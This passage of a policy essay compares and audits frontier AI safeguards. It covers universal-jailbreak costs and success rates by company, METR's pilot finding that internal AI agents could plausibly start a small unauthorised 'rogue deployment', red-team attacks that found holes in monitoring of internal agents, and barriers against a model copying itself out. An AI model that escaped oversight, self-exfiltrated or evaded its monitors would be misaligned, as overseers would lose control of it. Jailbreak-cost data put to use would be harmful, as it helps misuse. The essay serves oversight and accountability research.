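Giving every company's models the same test avoids much of this, because the testers can ignore what each company promised. The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced systems and found universal jailbreaks in every one whose safeguards it attacked. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts broke one system's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes using a publicly known flaw, but they needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the other's. Both attacks extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

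That is a difference of about 40 times, and the models' ages don't fully explain it. The institute found that even among recent releases, some fell to basic jailbreaks while others took many hours. *State of Jailbreaks* reports a range of about 30 minutes to five hours across companies' latest models. The institute thinks the main cause is how much work a company puts into its defences and which models it chooses to apply them to. More capable models were hardly any safer. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

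A single model's safeguards can also be strong in one field and weak in another. Companies have concentrated their efforts on biology, and the institute found it much easier to get dangerous answers in other fields. A good rating for biological weapons is therefore little evidence that a company's safeguards against hacking are adequate.

The institute did not name the companies behind these results and wrote that it did not intend to compare specific developers. The results show that safeguards vary widely, but readers can't match any figure to a company's adequacy rating.

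FAR.AI, a research non-profit, did name them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported tests of four models under identical conditions. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts and estimated how much an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The table shows the results beside the scores for documents.

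| Company | Stelling and colleagues, framework | Future of Life Institute, overall | Model FAR.AI tested | Cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| Google | 20% | C | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| xAI | 16% | F | Grok 4.5 | $58 |

The companies rank in the same order in every column, which gives some support to scoring companies on their documents. But with only four companies and a tie at the top, the test results would match the order of the framework scores by chance one time in 12, so the agreement is suggestive at best. The sizes of the gaps don't match. Google's framework scored about three-fifths as high as Anthropic's, while Google's model cost less than a fortieth as much to break. Google and OpenAI have the same letter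 grade in the index, so a reader couldn't tell from it how much their safeguards differed.

The dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with FAR.AI's tools, and a skilled attacker could do better. For some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. FAR.AI also held some attacks back and says that its test doesn't certify any model as secure. The $14,000 figure is less than half of the $30,000 that the novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues could spend. That novice would probably lack FAR.AI's tools, but could buy a jailbreak from someone who had similar ones.

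Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models but uses yet another unit, the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the figure for help with chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 12 of them for a better than even chance against the Google model and 50 against the OpenAI one. Google's rate is about four times OpenAI's. Google also did worse than OpenAI in FAR.AI's tests of older models, but by a much wider margin. The gap may have narrowed, or the two tests may measure different things.

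### METR's look inside four companies

External tests can't show how a company monitors the AI that its own staff use. For a pilot study of this monitoring, published in May 2026 as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI.

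METR studied the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which a group of AI agents runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. This could happen without a malicious user. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

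METR drew one conclusion about four companies and tried not to invite "salient comparisons" between them. The companies could not block the report, but each could redact or anonymise its own unpublished information. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider particularly relevant. METR said that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

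A company could also withdraw at any time before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If companies with worse monitoring are more likely to withdraw, the ones that remain will look better than the industry as a whole.

Naming the companies would not by itself have made the comparison fair. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring under a separate arrangement, and METR used the findings in this report. METR hopes to do similar work at other companies. Until it does, it will know about more weaknesses at Anthropic, partly because someone looked for them there, so ranking companies by known weaknesses would penalize Anthropic for allowing the testing.

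So far, outside evaluators have mostly been able to name models in their published results or get deep access to them, but not both. FAR.AI could name the models it attacked, presumably because it didn't need the companies' help. METR and the UK AI Security Institute depend on the companies' cooperation, and they published less about which companies did badly.

### Open-weight models

All of these comparisons assume that the developer controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so weight security doesn't apply. Users can remove the classifiers and train the model not to refuse, just as someone who stole a closed model's weights could. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that nobody can revoke access to a downloaded model.

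A developer that publishes a model's weights can still try a safeguard that stays with the weights, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. Suppose Tern removes material on cyberattacks before publishing a model's weights, and the model's score on a hacking test falls from 90% to 80%. The safeguard has doubled the share of tasks the model fails, but the model still completes most of them.

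An adequacy rating for such a model depends almost entirely on its capability. The developer has to show that the model is too weak to be dangerous, even after someone has tried to improve it. The score of 80% doesn't show this, because an attacker could train the model on the kind of material that Tern removed. A better test would be to give a team the weights, some hacking data and $10,000 worth of computing, then measure the model again. If the score rose to 90%, an attacker could undo the safeguard for at most $10,000. If it stayed near 80%, removing the material would have worked, although 80% might still be too high.

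The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that removing harmful data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while leaving useful ones intact, but says nobody yet knows how precise or effective the technique is in practice. The duration premise is even harder to support. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak in Fable 5 within days or weeks, whereas Tern couldn't repair copies that other people hold. Tern's rating would have to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy, even against retraining methods that don't exist yet.

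Some closed models have no stronger safeguards than open-weight models. The institute's experts broke the less well defended closed models about as quickly as the open-weight ones. The companies behind those closed models can still improve their safeguards, which is a large advantage if they do so.

Open-weight models are in one respect the easiest to rate, because anyone with enough computing power can retrain them and check the developer's claims without permission. But the groups that score developers' documents don't cover every developer of such models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists Kimi K3 among the most capable open-weight models, but SaferAI's study, METR's survey and the Future of Life Institute's index don't include its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot.

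Open-weight models also limit what a closed model's safeguards can achieve. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If a company publishes a risk report every six months, an equivalent model without safeguards may therefore appear before its next report. The company's safeguards would still have given others several months to fix software and prepare, a period the institute calls an "adaptation buffer".

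### What a shared scale would need

RAND's scale for the security of model weights is based on how many people and how much time and money an attacker has. There is no agreed equivalent for safeguards against misuse, but a company could describe its own in similar terms. For example, it could say that they would stop a novice with $30,000 and three months but might not stop a trained biologist with the same resources.

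Companies would also need to agree on what counts as a successful attack. At $200 an hour, the seven hours that the UK AI Security Institute's experts spent on the better-defended system would cost $1,400, a tenth of the $14,000 in FAR.AI's test of Fable 5. The two tests differed too much for this gap to show that the system was ten times weaker than Fable 5. The institute used human experts and wanted answers nearly as good as an unguarded model's, while FAR.AI used automated attacks and counted the share of requests that got through. A shared scale would fix the questions, the grading and the effort, so that every company's safeguards faced an equally hard test.

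The test would have to cover more than the public version of a model, or it would miss gaps like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms. A grade should therefore come with a list of the routes the testers checked, as well as an expiry date and the time the company takes to fix a jailbreak. Testers would need to test open-weight models separately, after retraining them with a stated budget.

If a test is published, a company can train its safeguards to pass it. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for a similar reason, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions are good. A government body could probably hold the questions and let several independent experts inspect them.

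The hardest part is deciding which grade is enough for which capability. FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its leaderboard, built entirely from defences already in use at AI developers. A company therefore can't easily claim that the standard is impossible to meet, and FAR.AI presents it only as a minimum. But defences can be in use without being good enough. If every developer had defences like Grok 4.5's, a standard built this way would be very low. To call a grade adequate, someone has to estimate how much harm would remain at that grade and decide how much is acceptable.

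Companies are unlikely to agree on a common standard among themselves, since any choice would favour some of them. Legislators have started to propose giving the decision to someone else. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up tests for advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models.

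## Independent review and legal duties

Outsiders can usually check a company's rating of its safeguards only if the company invites them. The laws in force mainly require companies to write down their own standards and follow them, though legislators may eventually let a regulator decide whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can ask whether a safeguard exists, whether it worked over a period, and whether it is enough. Suppose Tern, the invented company, requires a second employee to approve every access to its weights. The auditor reads the system's settings to confirm that the rule exists. The auditor then checks whether it worked by picking 25 accesses at random from the past six months and looking for the second approval on each. If one access in ten had skipped approval, the sample would include at least one of them about 93% of the time.

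This kind of sampling suits bookkeeping, where a few small errors do little harm. It works less well for weight security, because a thief needs only one unapproved access. If one access in 1,000 lacked approval, a sample of 25 would include no unapproved accesses more than 97% of the time. Tern's auditor would do better to have a program check every access.

Even a perfect record wouldn't show that a second approval is enough to protect the weights. To judge that, the auditor needs a criterion. If Tern has promised to stop criminal gangs, the auditor can hire ten professional hackers and see how far they get, but if it has only promised "appropriate" security, there is nothing to compare the results with. Financial auditors have published accounting rules, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI developers. RAND's security levels come closest, though they don't specify which models need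 which level. Anthropic's SOC 2 certificate is evidence that its controls worked over a period, but not that they would stop a particular thief.

A reviewer can check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion even without an agreed criterion for acceptable risk. This is useful because a flawed argument is a problem whatever level of risk is acceptable. But a conclusion that uses a word like "low" can be misunderstood. The company might mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year and the reviewer 1 in 100, and both could agree that the risk is "low" without noticing the tenfold difference.

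A review's value also depends on what the reviewer could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. The lowest covers time-limited audits of a system, and the highest calls for continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels measure only the auditor's confidence, so an audit at the highest level could still find that the company's safeguards are poor.

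### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's reviews are the best public evidence of what happens when an outsider checks a developer's argument. METR's publication list, *Updates*, includes five reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

| Review | What it covered | What METR worked from |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Drafts with and without redactions, other non-public evidence, interviews with staff |
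| March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February risk report | Non-public materials, including some from an earlier review |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August risk report | The internal version of the report only |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |

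In the pilot, Anthropic argued that its models, and some future ones, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on non-public information, but METR still had to assume that Anthropic had answered many of its questions in good faith. METR acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. These limits place the pilot well below the top of the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose.

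METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more favourable about how Anthropic presented its evidence, which METR found generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places. Anthropic revised the report during the process, so METR published separate reviews of the 11 February version and a version it received on 3 March. It also explained how they differed, so readers can see what changed.

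### The right rating on inadequate evidence

The May review is the most instructive of the five because METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but rejected Anthropic's argument for that rating. METR assessed whether Anthropic's report gave readers adequate information, whether its analysis was rigorous, and what Anthropic should do to reduce the risk.

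Most of METR's objections concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions' framing could have influenced the replies. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It concluded that the results gave little information about the overall level of risk.

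A small survey can rule out little. Suppose a company asks 15 researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and all 15 answers are recorded as no. At 95% confidence, the share of all its researchers who would say yes could still be as high as 18%. If one of those answers was really a blank from someone who would have said yes, the upper limit rises to about 28%. Anthropic made this kind of mistake when it counted one missing response as negative.

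METR also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. AI could greatly speed up research before it automates the whole job, and that speed-up could contribute to the same danger. A survey in which everyone says the model can't replace a researcher would not detect the speed-up.

Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Such reports could only have appeared after release, so Anthropic couldn't have used their absence to decide whether to release the model.

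Anthropic then prepared changes to the report, and METR reviewed those too. METR had no remaining issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence, but still thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It recommended a larger survey sample, more finely graded answers and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

### The reviews of the August report

METR reviewed the August report in two parts and had very different access for each. The October review covered misalignment. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, although Anthropic wrote that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

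Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on the internal version of the report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's argument held together but couldn't check its claims against the company's records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After Anthropic commented, METR made small changes to wording and improved some of its methodology, but did not change any conclusions.

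The November review came out of a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although Anthropic had said they had not. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger.

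The disagreement shows what deep access adds. In May, METR could say that a survey was weak, but by November it had enough information to question whether Anthropic was right about the threshold. However, in the accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

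Readers can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it wanted to remove confidential details that might speed up its competitors. That reason is sensible here, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would help rivals do the same. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

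A redacted review is still useful, because METR has less reason than Anthropic to favour a reassuring conclusion. But readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, and a second evaluator can't check METR's reasoning from the public version. If Anthropic gave the same records to another evaluator and both independently reached the same conclusion, readers would have a better reason to believe it.

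### What nobody at METR reviewed

None of the five reviews covers Anthropic's rating on chemical and biological weapons or its defences against theft of model weights. The most specific claims about safeguards in adequacy ratings concern these two subjects.

Weight security is a small exception. Anthropic's August report includes a passage on it in an appendix to the misalignment section, among the measures that can block a model from doing harm, so Jurkovic and colleagues had some material on the subject. But reading a description of a barrier doesn't test it, and a barrier that stops a model from copying itself out of the company may not stop a gang or a dishonest employee.

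The gap probably exists because METR specialises in what AI systems can do on their own, and a review of the weapons sections would need biologists and chemists. American and British government testers have attacked Anthropic's classifiers to test them, and the classifiers are one of the safeguards that the weapons rating depends on. But testing them is a narrower task than judging whether the whole rating follows from the evidence.

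The weapons rating was also the one that turned out to rest on a false premise, because the classifiers had not been running on the contractors' platforms. A reviewer with access to Anthropic's systems might have discovered this, but one who read only the February report could not have, because the report did not mention those platforms.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report. When the report came out, thezvi noted that the Trust had not done so and recommended that it request one next time, at a minimum. The weapons sections would be a good place to start.

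### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. It announced the first METR team on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian report *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"*, writes that METR has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues working on alignment. METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally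 privileged material and details of model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These terms clearly improve on those of the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked entirely. It is harder to tell how much they improve on the terms for the November publications. METR said in those publications that Anthropic had a right to redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from them. The new terms will be easier to judge when METR publishes findings that embarrass the company.

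Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. METR's access is similar, but it can only publish its findings, while a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does. METR's advantage is that it can speak publicly, whereas bank examiners mostly report in confidence.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm, as evaluators. It says the company is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. SecureBio has the expertise to review the biological weapons rating that METR has not covered.

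Embedded evaluators should be most useful for checking the coverage and duration premises. An outsider who reads a report every six months sees only the routes the company remembered to list, as they were when the report was written. An embedded evaluator can hear about a new contractor platform, which few report writers would think to mention, and ask the same day whether the classifiers run on it.

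### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a questionable fit for that rule. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

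Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. Accenture's managers would probably not risk the firm's reputation for that amount. But Faculty, the specialist AI business inside Accenture that will lead the work, is much smaller, and losing the contract could be serious for the people who write the assessments.

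Accenture's use of Claude is a more serious concern. If its evaluators found a problem serious enough to take a model out of service, its programmers could lose a tool they rely on, and Accenture might have to explain to clients why it had installed the model for them. This doesn't prove that Accenture's findings would be biased, but a reassuring finding from Accenture would be weaker evidence than the same finding from an organisation with no stake in the result.

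Anthropic acknowledges the funding problem. It would prefer money from a pooled fund or from governments, and says it is paying evaluators directly because neither exists yet. With a pooled fund, an evaluator could criticise a company without losing its income, provided that the company had no say in how the fund was spent. Financial auditing has a similar problem because companies pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues discuss the risks of this model and the alternatives to it in an appendix.

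METR, by contrast, is a non-profit, and it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Losing one company's goodwill would not close it down, but METR would lose access to that company. Its study of four companies depended on firms that could withdraw before publication.

Independent evaluators also need to be competent. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the independence of the field. Discussing METR's access, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reports. If a second team can't repeat a test, nobody can tell whether a good result reflects the safeguards or the people who tested them.

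Giving evaluators an employee's access also creates a security risk, because each of them is one more person a thief could target. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used for public AI models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. ASL-3 safeguards don't have to stop insiders who can reach the systems that hold the model's weights, and evaluators with that access would be among those insiders. The company should therefore give evaluators no more access to the weights than their work requires.

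### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has also given METR internal access. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR had done similar work at Anthropic earlier in the year, so outsiders now have evidence that both companies' monitoring had vulnerabilities their own staff had not found.

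METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, as it did with Claude Opus 5.5. A year earlier, it reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing how dangerous its open-weight gpt-oss models could become, and OpenAI reported how it had followed up on the recommendations. The review was especially useful then because a company can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have copies.

Google took part in METR's four-company study, but METR lists no separate review of a Google report. Outsiders judging whether the evidence for a Google rating is adequate therefore have to rely largely on Google's own account. The same is true for most of OpenAI's ratings, because METR's work there has focused on particular models, methods and monitoring systems.

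### How late the reviews arrive

Even a good review is less useful if the models have changed by the time it appears. METR published its review of the misalignment section 97 days after the August report's cut-off date of 15 July, and its review of the automated research section 113 days after it. If Anthropic had issued its next report three months after the August one, the earliest date its policy suggests, the new report would have replaced the old one only nine days after the second review came out in November.

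By then Anthropic had newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which METR had already tested in September. But the conclusion available from METR in November covered only the July models. METR had found it plausible that those models had crossed the automated research threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

Some delay is unavoidable, because a careful review takes weeks and the company needs time to check for secrets. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by starting before the report is finished. They could also publish brief notices when they find that a premise no longer holds and explain later.

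### European duties

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on safeguards now in force. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the equipment it runs on. The Act does not define "adequate" by which attackers the protection must stop, so, like the companies' frameworks, it leaves open how much protection is enough.

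The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes into more detail. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and a company that doesn't sign has to show this another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

Under that chapter, a company must set tiers of risk, explain how it decides which risks are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It sends its reasoning to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, in a model report. The report must include the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning would no longer hold. To list those conditions properly, a developer has to say what would make its duration premise false, which most published ratings do not do.

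For weight security, the company must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its measures should stop. The goal must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect given its models' current and likely future capabilities. This is similar to RAND's approach of defining security by the attacker, but it doesn't use RAND's levels, so a company can choose its own description of an attacker such as a criminal gang.

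It is unclear whether Anthropic and Google meet the requirement to include insiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes insiders with access to the systems that process its weights. Google's 2025 framework set SL2 for models that help with weapons, and SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders. Neither company is necessarily in breach, because each could have a broader goal in the documents it gives the AI Office, or could argue that controls such as a second person's approval cover insiders well enough. The AI Office, unlike the public, can ask them whether either is the case.

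The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since few people would steal a model when they could download a better one for free. It also allows a strong open-weight release to immediately remove the security commitment for a rival's older models.

A company that has signed the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The model report must include or link to the evaluators' findings. Evaluators test the model and its safeguards, but the company still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

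The European Commission can challenge that decision. The Act gave it enforcement powers over these developers from August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, require stronger safeguards, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. METR lacks these powers. Much of the process is confidential, however, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a model is still on the market because the AI Office was satisfied with its safeguards or because it hasn't examined them yet.

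### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, decide whether their safeguards are adequate, use third parties to assess both, and protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders.

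The company has to describe all this, but the act doesn't set a minimum level for any of it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to hire an auditor. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of AI.

SB 53 prohibits a company from violating its own published framework or making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Courts could therefore settle some disputes about what a framework's wording means. For example, the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned whether OpenAI had followed a rule in its own framework, and a court could decide which reading of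 that rule was correct.

A false statement isn't a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's February rating is a useful test of this exception. The rating relied on classifiers that did not cover the contractors, and nothing suggests that the people who wrote it knew. It is less clear that failing to check was reasonable, given that about 50,000 people were using those platforms. A strict reading would encourage companies to look harder for gaps before they publish, but might also discourage them from disclosing gaps they find later.

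The duty to follow a published framework has a similar side effect, since a company is safer from lawsuits if it promises less. A developer can violate a framework that requires a classifier to withstand 50 hours of testers' attempts to break it, but it can hardly violate one that only commits it to weighing all the evidence. The act gave xAI no reason to keep its numerical pass marks, which it removed in June 2026, six months after the act took effect. It may have had better reasons than legal risk for removing them, as the marks were not very good.

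Companies also have limited duties to report thefts. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company that discovered a foreign government had quietly stolen its weights might therefore have nothing to report under that heading. Because observers can infer little from the absence of announced thefts, requiring companies to report every confirmed theft to the state in confidence would be an easy improvement.

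The act also lets a company make redactions to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, but the company must describe and justify them as far as it can and keep the original text for five years. This helps investigators more than readers, since the unredacted version should still exist if a court case depends on what the company knew when it rated its safeguards.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, its requirements for large developers are broadly similar to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that don't pose an immediate danger to life. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue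 for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

| | What the developer must show | Who checks | Outside evaluators | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Risks are acceptable by criteria it sets and justifies, and security meets a goal that names attackers | European Commission | Required for signatories, with exceptions | Yes |
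| California, SB 53 | It has published a framework, follows it and does not mislead the public | Attorney general | Must disclose how far it used them | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | A new state office and the attorney general | No general duty to hire an auditor | No |

### Pledges and proposals

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 goes further than either state on outside checks, but only as a pledge. Its signatories, including Anthropic, promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise by giving an evaluator a full set of internal records or just an account on a public chatbot. Anthropic wrote that same month that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings.

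Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed making some of this compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible law with five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to control the overall pace of advanced AI. He describes the outline as early and says that Anthropic has begun to follow parts of it voluntarily. A new law could stop Anthropic from ending METR's employee-like access if their relationship deteriorated, which neither the EU Code nor SB 53 would do.

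The bills in Congress that would create a new regulator have also not passed. Their main advantage over only requiring companies to hire auditors is that a regulator could set the standard that auditors need. If Congress required audits without a common standard, auditors would have to judge each company by that company's own framework. A company that promised SL2 and achieved it would pass, while one that promised SL4 but reached only SL3 would fail, even though its weights would be harder to steal.
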